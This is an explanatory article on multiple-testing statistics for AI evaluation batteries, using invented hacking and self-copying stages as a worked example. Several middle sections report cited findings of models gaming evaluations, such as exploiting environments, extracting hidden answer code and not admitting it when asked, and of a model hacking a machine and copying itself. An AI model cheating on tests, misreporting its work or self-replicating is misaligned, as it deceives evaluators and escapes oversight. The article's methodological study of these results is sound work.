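# Multiple testing in batteries of AI evaluations where one failure implies another

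## Why a battery of tests has to be analysed as a whole

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with testing several hypotheses at once. Every statistical test has some chance of reporting an effect that is not there, and someone who runs many tests takes that chance many times. AI evaluators routinely face this problem. Before a developer releases a large language model, its staff or outside evaluators run dozens of tests on the model. Some measure what it can do, such as break into a computer network, and others measure what it tends to do, such as refuse a dangerous request or mislead a user. A battery is a set of tests that an evaluator runs on one or more models and reports together.

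The tests in a battery are often logically linked as well, so that one finding can imply another. For example, a model that completes a whole attack has completed each of its stages. Statistical procedures that use these links can detect more without raising more false alarms. Statisticians developed most of the theory for other purposes, especially clinical trials, and its use on AI data is recent.

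*Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Shaffer's 1995 review of the field, quotes the French mathematician Cournot, who in 1843 imagined an investigator sorting births by legitimacy, birth order, and the parents' age and profession, in search of a group with an unusual share of boys. The public hears only about the split that looked interesting, so it cannot judge whether chance produced the result. Cournot thought this problem was insoluble, and sustained statistical work on it began only in the late 1940s. Readers of AI evaluations cannot judge the role of chance either when an evaluator runs forty tests on a model and publishes only the one alarming result.

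### A single test and its two errors

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a test network. The same model succeeds on one run and fails on the next, so the evaluator repeats the test and counts. What matters is the true rate, the proportion of successes over an unlimited number of runs, and the evaluator sets a threshold for it, here 10%. If the true rate lies above the threshold, the model has the failure. (The vocabulary is slightly perverse: the model's success at the attack is what counts as a failure.)

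The null hypothesis, or null for short, is the statement that a test tries to reject. Here it says that the true rate is at or below 10%. Rejecting it means flagging the model. The decision rests on the p-value, which is the probability, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For a count of successes the calculation is elementary. Take the highest rate that the null allows, 10%, and add up the binomial probabilities of the observed count and everything above it. For 12 successes in 50 runs,

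p = Σ C(50, j) · 0.1^j · 0.9^(50−j), summed over j = 12, …, 50,

which comes to about 0.0032. In other words, a model that succeeds on exactly 10% of runs would reach 12 or more successes in about three batches of 50 out of a thousand. This is not the probability that the null is true, though people often read it that way. The evaluator rejects the null when the p-value is no larger than a significance level α, by convention 5%.

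The evaluator can make two errors. A Type I error, or false rejection, is flagging a model whose true rate is at or below the threshold. A Type II error, or miss, is failing to flag a model whose true rate is above the threshold. The level α caps the probability of a Type I error. In this example the actual probability is below the cap because the number of successes must be a whole number. The p-value first drops below 5% at ten successes, and a model with a true rate of exactly 10% has ten or more successes 2.45% of the time.

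Power is the probability of rejecting a null that is false. It depends on how far the truth lies from the threshold and on the number of runs. With 50 runs and a cut-off of ten successes, the evaluator flags a model with a true rate of 30% about 96% of the time, but flags a model with a true rate of 20% only about 56% of the time, even though that rate is twice what the threshold permits. So a test that flags nothing may have had too few runs. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the American drug regulator's guidance on trials that measure several outcomes, states that failure to reject a null does not show that the null is true. Showing that a model lacks a failure takes a different test, in which the null is that the model has the failure.

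High statistical power takes a lot of testing in AI evaluation too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of how much the scores of AI agents vary from run to run, reports that at the typical variation in its experiments, detecting a 2% improvement between two agents takes nine runs per agent for 80% power and fifteen for 95%. Detecting rare behaviour takes even more testing. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, an evaluator needs 299 roughly independent prompts before the chance of seeing no harmful output falls below 5%. For a rate of one in a thousand, the same calculation gives about 3,000 prompts.

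### How false findings accumulate

Now let the evaluator run m tests, each at level α, and suppose that every null is true. Each test avoids a false rejection with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all m tests avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, and the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

For six independent tests of true null hypotheses at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26.5%. It exceeds 50% at fourteen tests and reaches 64% at twenty. The FDA guidance gives about 22% for ten independent outcomes tested at 2.5% each.

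The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which AI tests seldom are. When tests are related, the chance of at least one false positive can be lower. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared them in all six pairs. At least one pair came out as different in 19.2% of the repetitions, which is less than the 26.5% that independence would give but still nearly four times the nominal 5%.

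The number of comparisons also grows faster than people expect. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which accompanies a software package for small AI evaluations, gives the example of a grid of eight models and five prompts, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairwise comparisons. If none of the combinations differed and each test had a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the analyst would find 39 differences on average. Dependence between the tests does not change this average, because the average number of false findings is the sum of the individual probabilities.

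The oldest approach is to hold the familywise error rate (FWER) at 5%. The FWER is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family, which is the set of tests over which the evaluator controls the error rate. This control is useful only if it holds whichever null hypotheses are true. Shaffer warns that some procedures control the FWER only when all the nulls are true, and this guarantee does not cover a battery in which the model has some of the failures.

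A familywise rate of 5% is easy to misread as a promise that only 5% of the flags are false. It is no such promise: if the model has none of the failures, every flag is false, however rarely one occurs. The share of false flags is a separate quantity, and Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling it directly. Write V for the number of false rejections and R for the number of all rejections. Then

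FWER = P(V ≥ 1) and FDR = E(V/R),

with V/R counted as zero when nothing is rejected. The false discovery rate (FDR) is thus the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. When every null is true the two rates coincide, because any rejection at all makes V/R equal to 1. Otherwise the FDR is never the larger of the two. Consider a battery of a hundred tests with twenty flags, one of them false. By the familywise standard an error has occurred, and it counts exactly as much as twenty false flags would; in terms of the share, one flag in twenty is wrong. Someone screening for behaviour worth a closer look can live with that. It is harder to accept where a single flag would stop a release.

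### The Bonferroni rule

The simplest way to control the FWER is to test each of the m nulls at level α/m. The justification is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Let the events be the false rejections. Only true nulls can produce them, so if m₀ of the m nulls are true,

P(at least one false rejection) ≤ m₀ · α/m ≤ α.

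The bound holds however the test results depend on one another, which is why the FDA guidance describes the method as free of assumptions. Each p-value still has to be valid by itself. An evaluator who cares most about one test can give it a larger share of the 5%, as long as the shares add up to 5% and the evaluator fixes them before seeing the data.

Despite its reputation for excessive caution, Bonferroni is only slightly stricter than necessary when the tests are independent. For six tests, solving 1 − (1 − p)^6 = 0.05 gives a per-test level of 0.0085, where Bonferroni gives 0.0083. The union bound is exact only if no two false rejections ever happen together, and the lecture-style notes *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explain that rare independent events almost never do. A correction much more generous than Bonferroni needs some further fact about the battery, such as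 strong positive association between the tests or logical relations between the nulls.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power, and how much this matters depends on the size of the effects. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, Bonferroni correction reduced the rate of false findings from 19.2% to 4.2%. On real data from six open models of similar quality answering 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, five of the fifteen pairwise differences were significant before correction and three after it. Large effects remain significant under much stricter corrections. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attaching an image changes whether models refuse a request, ran 69 tests, and 36 of them pass a single Bonferroni correction for all 69, at a threshold of about 0.0007.

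### How often AI papers use statistics at all

Most AI benchmark papers use no statistical tests to compare results, so they have nothing to correct for multiple testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, up to 2024, for new benchmarks of language models. Keyword filtering, followed by screening by a language model and then by experts, left 445 articles, which 29 reviewers coded. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo says that 16% of over 400 papers report any statistics, which is slightly looser than what the review measured.

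The 16% figure needs some care. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement over the whole questionnaire was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review concerns papers that introduce benchmarks, which are a different kind of document from a developer's safety report on a new model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI evaluation, also rightly cautions that a difference reported without an error bar may still be real. The review does not report the share of papers that corrected for multiple tests, but it cannot be higher than 16%, because only papers that ran tests could correct for them.

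### A reference battery

We can compare procedures on the same numbers by using an invented example. An evaluator runs a network-takeover test 50 times and records whether the model reaches each of three stages, which are gaining a foothold on the network (A1), obtaining administrator rights (A2), and taking full control (A3). In 50 separate runs of a self-copying test, the evaluator records whether the model obtains a server (B1), copies itself there (B2), and keeps the copy running (B3). For each of the six stages, the null hypothesis is that the true rate is at most 10%. The p-values are one-sided because only rates above that threshold matter.

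| Test | Stage | Successes in 50 runs | p-value | Uncorrected, 0.05 | Bonferroni, 0.0083 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Foothold | 12 | 0.0032 | flag | flag |
| A2 | Administrator rights | 11 | 0.0094 | flag | – |
| A3 | Full control | 10 | 0.0245 | flag | – |
| B1 | Server | 10 | 0.0245 | flag | – |
| B2 | Copy made | 9 | 0.0579 | – | – |
| B3 | Copy kept running | 8 | 0.1221 | – | – |

Without correction, the evaluator flags four of the six stages. With a Bonferroni correction, it flags only the foothold. A2's p-value is about 0.001 above the corrected threshold. The correction raises the number of successes needed for a flag from ten to twelve. For a model with a true success rate of 20% on a stage, this cuts the chance of a flag from 56% to 29%.

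The counts are made up, but the stages are realistic. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested whether models could break into a machine and start a working copy of themselves on it. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B gained full administrative access in 58% of 48 runs and produced a responding copy in 33%.

In the invented battery, as in that experiment, a run can reach a later stage only by passing through the earlier ones. The ten runs that end in full control are among the eleven with administrator rights, and those eleven are among the twelve with a foothold. The true rate therefore cannot rise from one stage to the next, so if the model takes full control in more than 10% of runs (failure A3), it must also gain a foothold in more than 10% (failure A1).

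The Bonferroni correction applies a threshold of 0.0083 to all six tests even though one failure can imply another, just as it would if the tests concerned unrelated abilities. Shaffer observes that when hypotheses are logically related, some combinations of true and false nulls are impossible. By no longer guarding against those combinations, Shaffer notes, a procedure gains power while keeping the familywise error rate at α.

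## How one failure can imply another

One failure implies another when a model cannot have the first without the second. In the reference battery, for example, full control (A3) implies a foothold (A1). Statistical procedures work with null hypotheses, and the implication between nulls is reversed. If the foothold rate is at most 10%, the full-control rate is also at most 10%, so if the null for A1 is true, the null for A3 is true as well.

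A null can be seen as a set of triples (θ₁, θ₂, θ₃), where each triple gives one model's true rates for the three takeover stages. The design of the test allows only triples with θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ θ₃. The null for A1 is the set of triples with θ₁ ≤ 10%. Each of these also has θ₃ ≤ 10%, so the null for A1 lies inside the null for A3. The reverse is not true, since a model that gains a foothold in 30% of runs and full control in 5% is in the null for A3 but not the null for A1. *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Loper, Lei and colleagues, 2019) represents such nulls as points in a graph, where a null can be false only if all the nulls above it are false. The paper's application is in biology, but in a similar graph of the takeover stages, the foothold would be at the top, with administrator rights and full control below it.

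### Where implications come from

One failure most clearly implies another in a task with stages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. If no attempt can reach a milestone without reaching the earlier ones, a model that finishes the attack in more than 10% of attempts also reaches every milestone in more than 10%.

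If a model carries out a whole attack, it must have completed the stages the attack requires, but a model can show every component skill in separate tests and still be unable to carry out the attack. Irregular built *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of simulated attacks, because models often do well on individual tasks but fail to string them together. The benchmark uses attack trees, diagrams that record the preconditions of each step, and an evaluator could read implications from them. If a step has two alternative preconditions, reaching it implies only that the model met at least one of them.

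A model's rate of completing a stage is also different from its skill at the task in that stage. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, which AISI noted does not necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. The null for each later stage is only that the model rarely completes that stage in this test, so it is true of a model that usually gets stuck earlier, whatever its skill with industrial systems.

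An evaluator can also compare one rate with two thresholds. A rate above 20% is also above 10%, so this implication always holds. In the reference battery, 12 footholds in 50 runs give a p-value of 0.0032 against the 10% threshold and 0.29 against the 20% threshold.

Many evaluations give a model several attempts at a task and ask whether any of them succeeds. A model that succeeds within two attempts has succeeded within three, so the failure defined for k attempts implies the failure defined for k + 1. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the rate of success within k attempts is

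1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q = 4%, the chance of at least one success is 4% with one attempt, 7.8% with two and 11.5% with three. With a threshold of 10%, the model has the failure at three attempts but not at two. A failure at one number of attempts implies a failure at any larger number if any success counts. If only the last answer counts, an extra attempt can lower the rate, because the model can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The same implication holds for compute budgets if a correct answer can't be replaced. In one arm of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first correct one, so a task that the model solved within 5 million tokens also counts as solved at any larger budget.

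For hazard categories, whether a failure in a subcategory implies a failure in the category depends on how the evaluator defines the category's null. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5 Instant*, for example, has separate rows for "sexual" and "sexual/minors" content. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2020), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, use an intersection hypothesis, which states that every null in a given set is true. Under this definition, a category fails if anything in it fails, so a subcategory failure implies a category failure. They describe such relations as "natural, but not universal", and an average over prompts is an exception. Suppose a tenth of a category's prompts belong to one subcategory, and the model fails on 30% of those and 2% of the rest. The category's failure rate is then 4.8%, well below a 10% threshold, while the subcategory's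 is far above it. The order of OpenAI's two scores also varies by model. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 0.806 on the category and 0.810 on the subcategory, while the three earlier models all score higher on the category.

If the average rate over several parts exceeds 10%, at least one part's rate exceeds 10%, because numbers that are all at most 10% cannot average more than 10%. But an evaluator who knows only the average cannot tell which part to flag. For example, rates of 4%, 5% and 24% average 11%, but only the third exceeds 10%.

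When models are compared in pairs, two null hypotheses can together imply a third. If models A and B are equally accurate, and B and C are too, then so are A and C. Shaffer (1986) notes in *Modified Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedures* that it is therefore impossible for exactly one of the three equalities to be false, because if A differs from B, C cannot equal both. One difference also implies another when shares add up to 100%. One of Shaffer's examples compares two teaching methods by the shares of students who pass, fail, or leave the course unfinished. If one share differs between the methods, at least one other must differ too. The same would hold for two models' shares of answers that comply, refuse or evade.

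### Counting the possible combinations

When no null implies anything about the others, m nulls can be true or false in 2^m combinations. Shaffer, following the statistician Holm, calls these free combinations. When implications between the nulls make some of these combinations impossible, the nulls have restricted combinations.

Only four combinations of failures are possible in the takeover test: none, the foothold alone, the foothold and administrator rights, or all three. The self-copying test also has four. No failure in one test implies a failure in the other, so any combination from one can occur with any combination from the other, and the battery has 4 × 4 = 16 possible combinations. If no failure implied another, there would be 2^6 = 64.

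| Set of nulls | Nulls | If all combinations were free | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of three stages | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Reference battery (two chains) | 6 | 64 | 16 |
| One chain of nine milestones | 9 | 512 | 10 |
| Pairwise equalities, four models | 6 | 64 | 15 |
| Pairwise equalities, six models | 15 | 32,768 | 203 |

A chain of m stages has m + 1 possible combinations, because they differ only in how far the failures extend. For equalities between models, the possible combinations are the ways of dividing the models into groups of equals. Shaffer works through the case of four models. All six equalities are true if all four models are equal, three if only three models are equal, two if the models form two separate equal pairs, one if only one pair is equal, and none if all four differ. Exactly four or five equalities therefore cannot be true. If any two models differ, at least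 three of the six equalities are false, because each of the other two models must differ from at least one of that pair.

A procedure for the reference battery has to control errors only in the 16 possible combinations. Disregarding the other 48 gives it extra power, but this is safe only if they really are impossible.

### What breaks an implication

A result at one stage implies a result at another only if the evaluator measures both rates under the same conditions. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that scores depend on the token budget, the number of submissions, and whether the model learns if a submission was correct. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports a similar effect on a suite of shorter hacking tasks. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest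 tasks. Without the cap, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. If an evaluator measured footholds under a tight cap and full control without one, a model could exceed 10% on full control and stay below 10% on footholds. Using different items, prompts or tools for the two stages can have the same effect.

The implication concerns the true rates, so it still holds when the two failures are measured in separate runs under identical conditions. But by chance, an evaluator may count nine footholds in one batch of runs and ten takeovers in another, even though the true foothold rate is higher.

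When stages are nested, failure at the later stage guarantees failure at the earlier one only if the later stage's threshold is at least as high. An evaluator might reasonably treat full control as more serious than a foothold and set the threshold at 5% for full control and 10% for a foothold. A model that gains a foothold in 8% of runs and full control in 6% then fails on full control (A3) but not on the foothold (A1).

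The network may also contain a route that its designers did not foresee. For example, a model might find a master password in a forgotten file and take control without passing through the designed foothold. Let s be the proportion of all runs that reach full control in this way. Every other run with full control also has a foothold, so

θ₃ ≤ θ₁ + s.

If the evaluator can show that s is at most 2%, a full-control rate above 12% still implies a foothold rate above 10%. The evaluator can also redefine each stage as "this point or any later one". This restores the exact implication, but the test then measures how far the model got rather than whether it can do what the stage is named after.

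Models can also take shortcuts by cheating. AISI warns that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has instead exploited the task or its environment, and reports that every model it tested for this behaviour attempted it. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) quotes AISI's definition of cheating, which covers shortcuts that are out of scope or against the rules, including an "unintended solution" that the task should not permit. An unforeseen route through the network can therefore count as cheating even if it is not deceptive. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations ranges from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), and three of the five models are above 10%. These are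 not rates of false success, because a run with cheating may not end in a recorded success, but they are large enough to matter when the threshold is 10%.

The way cheating attempts are scored can greatly change a result, as the research non-profit METR found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated in its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, so it could complete the task without the work the task was supposed to require. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When it counted them as successes,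 the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) but left no data for several informative long tasks. METR regards none of these numbers as a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions influence how often models cheat, which is another reason to keep them constant across linked tests.

For a single task, the three ways of scoring always produce rates in the same order. If n runs contain s honest successes and c runs that succeed by cheating, then

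s/n ≤ s/(n − c) ≤ (s + c)/n,

where the fractions treat the cheating runs as failures, leave them out, and treat them as successes. So the scoring rules themselves imply one another: a model that exceeds a threshold when cheating counts as failure exceeds it under either alternative. Suppose that four of the ten full-control runs in the reference battery used a shortcut. The p-value for full control is 0.38 if the evaluator counts them as failures (6 of 50), 0.31 if the evaluator discards them (6 of 46), and the original 0.0245 if they count as successes. If the shortcut also bypassed the foothold, there would be only eight footholds, with a p-value of 0.12, beside ten takeovers. An uncorrected test would then flag full control and not the foothold.

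Grading errors can reverse the order of the rates even if the model never takes a shortcut. Suppose the true rates are 9% for a foothold and 8% for full control, so neither failure is present. A grader that misses a fifth of the footholds records a foothold rate of 7.2%. If another grader wrongly credits full control in 4% of the runs that lack it, it records a full-control rate of 11.7%. Undetected cheating causes the same kind of error, and AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked.

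When both stages are graded on the same runs, the evaluator can detect some of these problems by searching the logs for runs with a recorded full takeover but no recorded foothold. Each such run is either a grading error or a case where the model found a way to take over without the foothold. Finding no such runs is weaker evidence that these problems are absent, because a grader might automatically credit a foothold whenever it records a takeover.

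### Regularities that are not implications

Researchers often observe that only models that solve the easy tasks solve the hard ones. This pattern describes the models tested so far, and the next model may be different, so it is not an implication that justifies removing the exceptions from the list of possible combinations. The pattern is also only approximate. AISI notes that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that they easily complete others that people find hard.

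On AISI's two ranges, for example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, so at that point every model that had completed Cooling Tower had also completed The Last Ones. The pattern rests on one model, but even the same pattern across a hundred models would not be an implication, because nothing in Cooling Tower requires an attacker to have broken into the network in The Last Ones.

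A procedure that exploits an implication controls false rejections only for the combinations of true and false hypotheses it treats as possible. If it rules out solving the hard task but not the easy one, and a model does exactly that, the guarantee doesn't cover that model, and the evaluator can't tell from the p-values alone. An observed regularity therefore doesn't justify ruling out a combination, though it can reasonably influence which test an evaluator runs first or how to divide the 5% between tests.

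### Reports that contradict themselves

K. R. Gabriel introduced the term coherence in 1969 for the requirement that a procedure that rejects a null must also reject every null that implies it. The null for the foothold implies the null for full control, so an evaluator who flags full control must also flag the foothold. In the graphs of Loper and colleagues, rejecting any null requires rejecting all the nulls above it.

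Both procedures in the reference battery's table are coherent, but only because the tests in each chain use the same runs and the same cut-off. A later stage never has more successes than an earlier one, so its p-value is never smaller. Dividing the 5% unequally among the tests can make the results incoherent. Suppose the evaluator cares most about full control and tests A3 at 0.03, leaving 0.004 for each of the other five tests. This is a valid Bonferroni correction, but it flags full control (p = 0.0245) and the foothold (p = 0.0032) without flagging administrator rights (p = 0.0094), even though no run in the battery took full control without administrator rights.

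The evaluator can repair this report by also flagging administrator rights, which does not raise the familywise error rate. If the added flag is false, the null for A2 is true. The null for A3 is then true as well, so the procedure had already made a false rejection when it flagged full control. This repair works only if the implication holds. If the takeovers came from a shortcut that bypassed the foothold, flagging the foothold because of them would be a mistake.

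Comparisons between models produce a more familiar contradiction. At the 5% level, a report rejects "A = B" (p = 0.03) but does not reject "A = B = C" (p = 0.07). Yet if A and B differ, the three models cannot all be equal. Both results can be calculated correctly. Suppose the models answered separate, large samples of equal size, and A and B differ by 2.17 standard errors, which gives p = 0.03. The joint test squares that number to get 4.71, then adds the square of the gap between C and the average of A and B, also measured in standard errors. If C is close to that average, the second square might be only 0.61, for a total of 5.32. Because the joint test allows for two ways of differing, chance alone produces a total this large 7% of the time. Including C thus adds only 0.61 to the total but raises the threshold for significance at 5% from 3.84 to 5.99.

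Coherence is one of several conditions of this kind. Izbicki and Esteves studied them in 2015, and *Logically-consistent hypothesis testing in the hexagon of oppositions* (2019) lists four. Monotonicity is essentially coherence under another name. Union consonance requires that if a procedure rejects each of several hypotheses, it also rejects the claim that at least one of them is true. Intersection consonance requires that if a procedure rejects the claim that all of them are true, it also rejects at least one of them individually. Without intersection consonance, an evaluator can conclude that three models are not all equal but be unable to name two that differ. That is frustrating but not contradictory, since the evidence for some difference can be stronger than the evidence for any particular one. *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence* (2021) examines a range of ways to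 combine p-values into a joint test and finds that consonance holds only when the test depends on the smallest p-value alone or the largest alone.

Invertibility, the remaining condition, links a hypothesis to its negation. A test with only two verdicts must reject exactly one of "the rate is at most 10%" and "the rate is above 10%". No test can do this and also keep its false rejection rate at 5%. If a model's true rate is almost exactly 10%, the probabilities of the two rejections still add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A tiny shift in the true rate, up or down, can make that rejection false.

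A third verdict, "undecided", removes the conflict. *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2022) describes a three-verdict test that satisfies all the conditions, and reports that these conditions imply a test based on a region of plausible values. Such a test accepts a hypothesis if every value in the region is consistent with it, rejects it if none is, and otherwise returns "undecided". For a single rate, the region can be a confidence interval. With 12 footholds in 50 runs, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 38%, entirely above the 10% threshold. With the eight successes of stage B3, it runs from about 7% to 29%, which includes the threshold, so the evaluator can neither flag the model for that stage nor clear it.

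## Closed testing and how implications add power

Closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel introduced in 1976, is a general method for controlling the familywise error rate, and its results are coherent by construction. It requires a test of every combination of null hypotheses. Logical relations between failures make some of these combinations impossible and others identical, and a procedure gains power from both.

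### The closure principle

The evaluator starts with the nulls of interest and adds all their intersections. The nulls of A1, A2 and B1 alone give seven: each null by itself, the three pairs, and all three together. For each intersection, the evaluator then chooses a local test, which rejects the intersection with probability at most α if it is true. The closure principle allows the evaluator to reject a null only if the local tests reject every intersection that includes it. Flagging A1 in this family takes four rejections: A1 alone, A1 with A2, A1 with B1, and all three.

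To see why this controls the FWER, let T be the set of true nulls. Their intersection is also true, so its local test rejects it with probability at most α. Since that intersection includes every null in T, the procedure can reject a null in T only if the local test rejects the intersection. The probability of any false rejection is therefore at most α. The evaluator does not need to know which nulls are in T, because the procedure tests the intersection of every set that T could be.

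Each local test uses the full α, however many nulls there are. The correction for multiple testing happens inside the local tests, because a test of an intersection has to combine several p-values. Closed testing also guarantees coherence. In the earlier example of a report that rejects "A = B" (p = 0.03) but not "A = B = C" (p = 0.07), a closed test built on the joint test would not reject "A = B", because it has not rejected "A = B = C", an intersection that includes "A = B".

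Closed testing is also the only method an evaluator needs for controlling the FWER. Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019), in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions*, credit Sonnemann with the proof that every FWER procedure either is a closed test or can be improved by one. Given any procedure that controls the FWER at α, we can define a local test that rejects an intersection whenever the procedure rejects at least one null in it. If the intersection is true, any such rejection is false, so it happens with probability at most α and the local test is valid. When the original procedure rejects a null, the local test rejects every intersection that includes that null, so the closed test rejects everything the original did, and perhaps more.

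### Holm's shortcut

The simplest local test is Bonferroni's, which rejects an intersection of k nulls if the smallest of their p-values is at most α/k. Six nulls have 2^6 − 1 = 63 intersections, but these don't all have to be tested separately. Suppose the smallest p-value in the battery is at most α/6. Any intersection that includes its null has at most six members and the same smallest p-value, so the local tests reject all of those intersections. The remaining intersections have at most five members, so the second-smallest p-value only has to be at most α/5. The thresholds continue to rise through α/4, α/3 and α/2 to α, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The intersection of that null with all the other remaining nulls is then not rejected, so none of those nulls can be rejected either.

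This is Holm's procedure, from *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979), which proved its error control directly from the union bound. On the reference battery, it flags A1 (p = 0.0032, threshold 0.0083) and A2 (p = 0.0094, threshold 0.0100). It stops at A3, whose p-value of 0.0245 exceeds the threshold of 0.0125, so it gives two flags, one more than Bonferroni. The intersection hypothesis for A3, B1, B2 and B3 is not rejected.

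Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and needs no extra assumption, so Holm argued that it should replace Bonferroni in all its uses. It gains more power when more nulls are badly wrong, because each early rejection loosens the threshold for the remaining tests. Holm's example has ten independent tests, four with no effect, four with an effect of six standard errors, and two with an effect of three. Bonferroni detects both of the three-standard-error effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure does so with probability 0.565. If every true effect is small, there are few early rejections and the two procedures perform almost alike.

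A closed test also yields adjusted p-values, which show how close each decision was. The adjusted p-value of a null is the largest p-value among the intersections that include it, and the evaluator rejects the null if this is at most α. With Holm's procedure, A1 has an adjusted p-value of 0.019, A2 has 0.047 and A3 has 0.098. Westfall (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, recommends reporting these values rather than only whether each null was rejected. He points out that assumptions are usually somewhat wrong, so an adjusted value of 0.045 might have been 0.053 under a more correct analysis. The flag on administrator rights should be read with the same caution.

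Replacing Bonferroni with a local test that is often more powerful can make a closed test worse at identifying individual failures. Fisher's combination test adds up the logarithms of all the p-values in an intersection, and it is often better than Bonferroni at detecting that at least one null in the set is false. Westfall ran closed tests with both on a classic data set of 7,129 genes from leukaemia patients. With Bonferroni local tests, 37 genes had adjusted p-values below 0.05, the smallest being 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. With Fisher's test, the smallest adjusted p-value was 1.000. To reject one gene's null, the closed test must also reject its intersection with thousands of unremarkable genes, which dilute a single strong result in Fisher's sum. Bonferroni uses only the smallest p-value in the intersection, so the unremarkable genes weaken it less. An evaluator who wants to identify particular failures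 should therefore be cautious about replacing Bonferroni.

### Impossible combinations

Holm's procedure divides α by the number of nulls not yet rejected, because all of them could be true. When implications rule that out, Shaffer's procedure divides α by the largest number of nulls that can still be true.

Suppose that comparing three models, X, Y and Z, gives p-values of 0.010 for X = Y, 0.030 for X = Z and 0.040 for Y = Z. Holm's and Shaffer's procedures both compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/3 = 0.0167 and reject X = Y. Holm's next threshold is 0.05/2 = 0.025, which is below 0.030, so Holm's procedure finds only one difference. But if X = Y is false, at most one of the other two equalities can be true. Shaffer's procedure therefore uses a divisor of 1, both remaining p-values pass at 0.05, and it finds all three differences. Testing both remaining nulls at 5% needs no further correction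 because at most one of them can produce a false rejection.

Closed testing has fewer intersection hypotheses to test when the nulls are logically related. Three logically unrelated nulls have seven intersections, but the three pairwise equalities among three models have only four distinct ones, as Westfall notes, because any two of the equalities together imply that all three models are equal.

With four models, there are six pairwise equalities to test. After the first rejection, Holm's method allows for five true equalities, but at most three can be true.

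| Step | Holm's divisor | Holm's threshold | Shaffer's divisor | Shaffer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.0083 | 6 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0100 | 3 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0125 | 3 | 0.0167 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.0167 | 3 | 0.0167 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0250 | 2 | 0.0250 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.0500 | 1 | 0.0500 |

For larger groups a recursive formula gives the possible counts. If j of the k models form one group of equals, that group contributes j(j − 1)/2 true equalities, and the other k − j models contribute any number that is possible for k − j models. Writing S(k) for the set of possible counts,

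S(k) = all values j(j − 1)/2 + x, with x in S(k − j) and j = 1, …, k,

where S(0) and S(1) contain only zero. For ten models and 45 equalities, the largest counts are 45, 36, 29 and 28. The benefit is greatest at the second step, and it shrinks as the group grows. Shaffer's second threshold is twice Holm's for three models, 1.67 times for four, and 1.22 times for ten.

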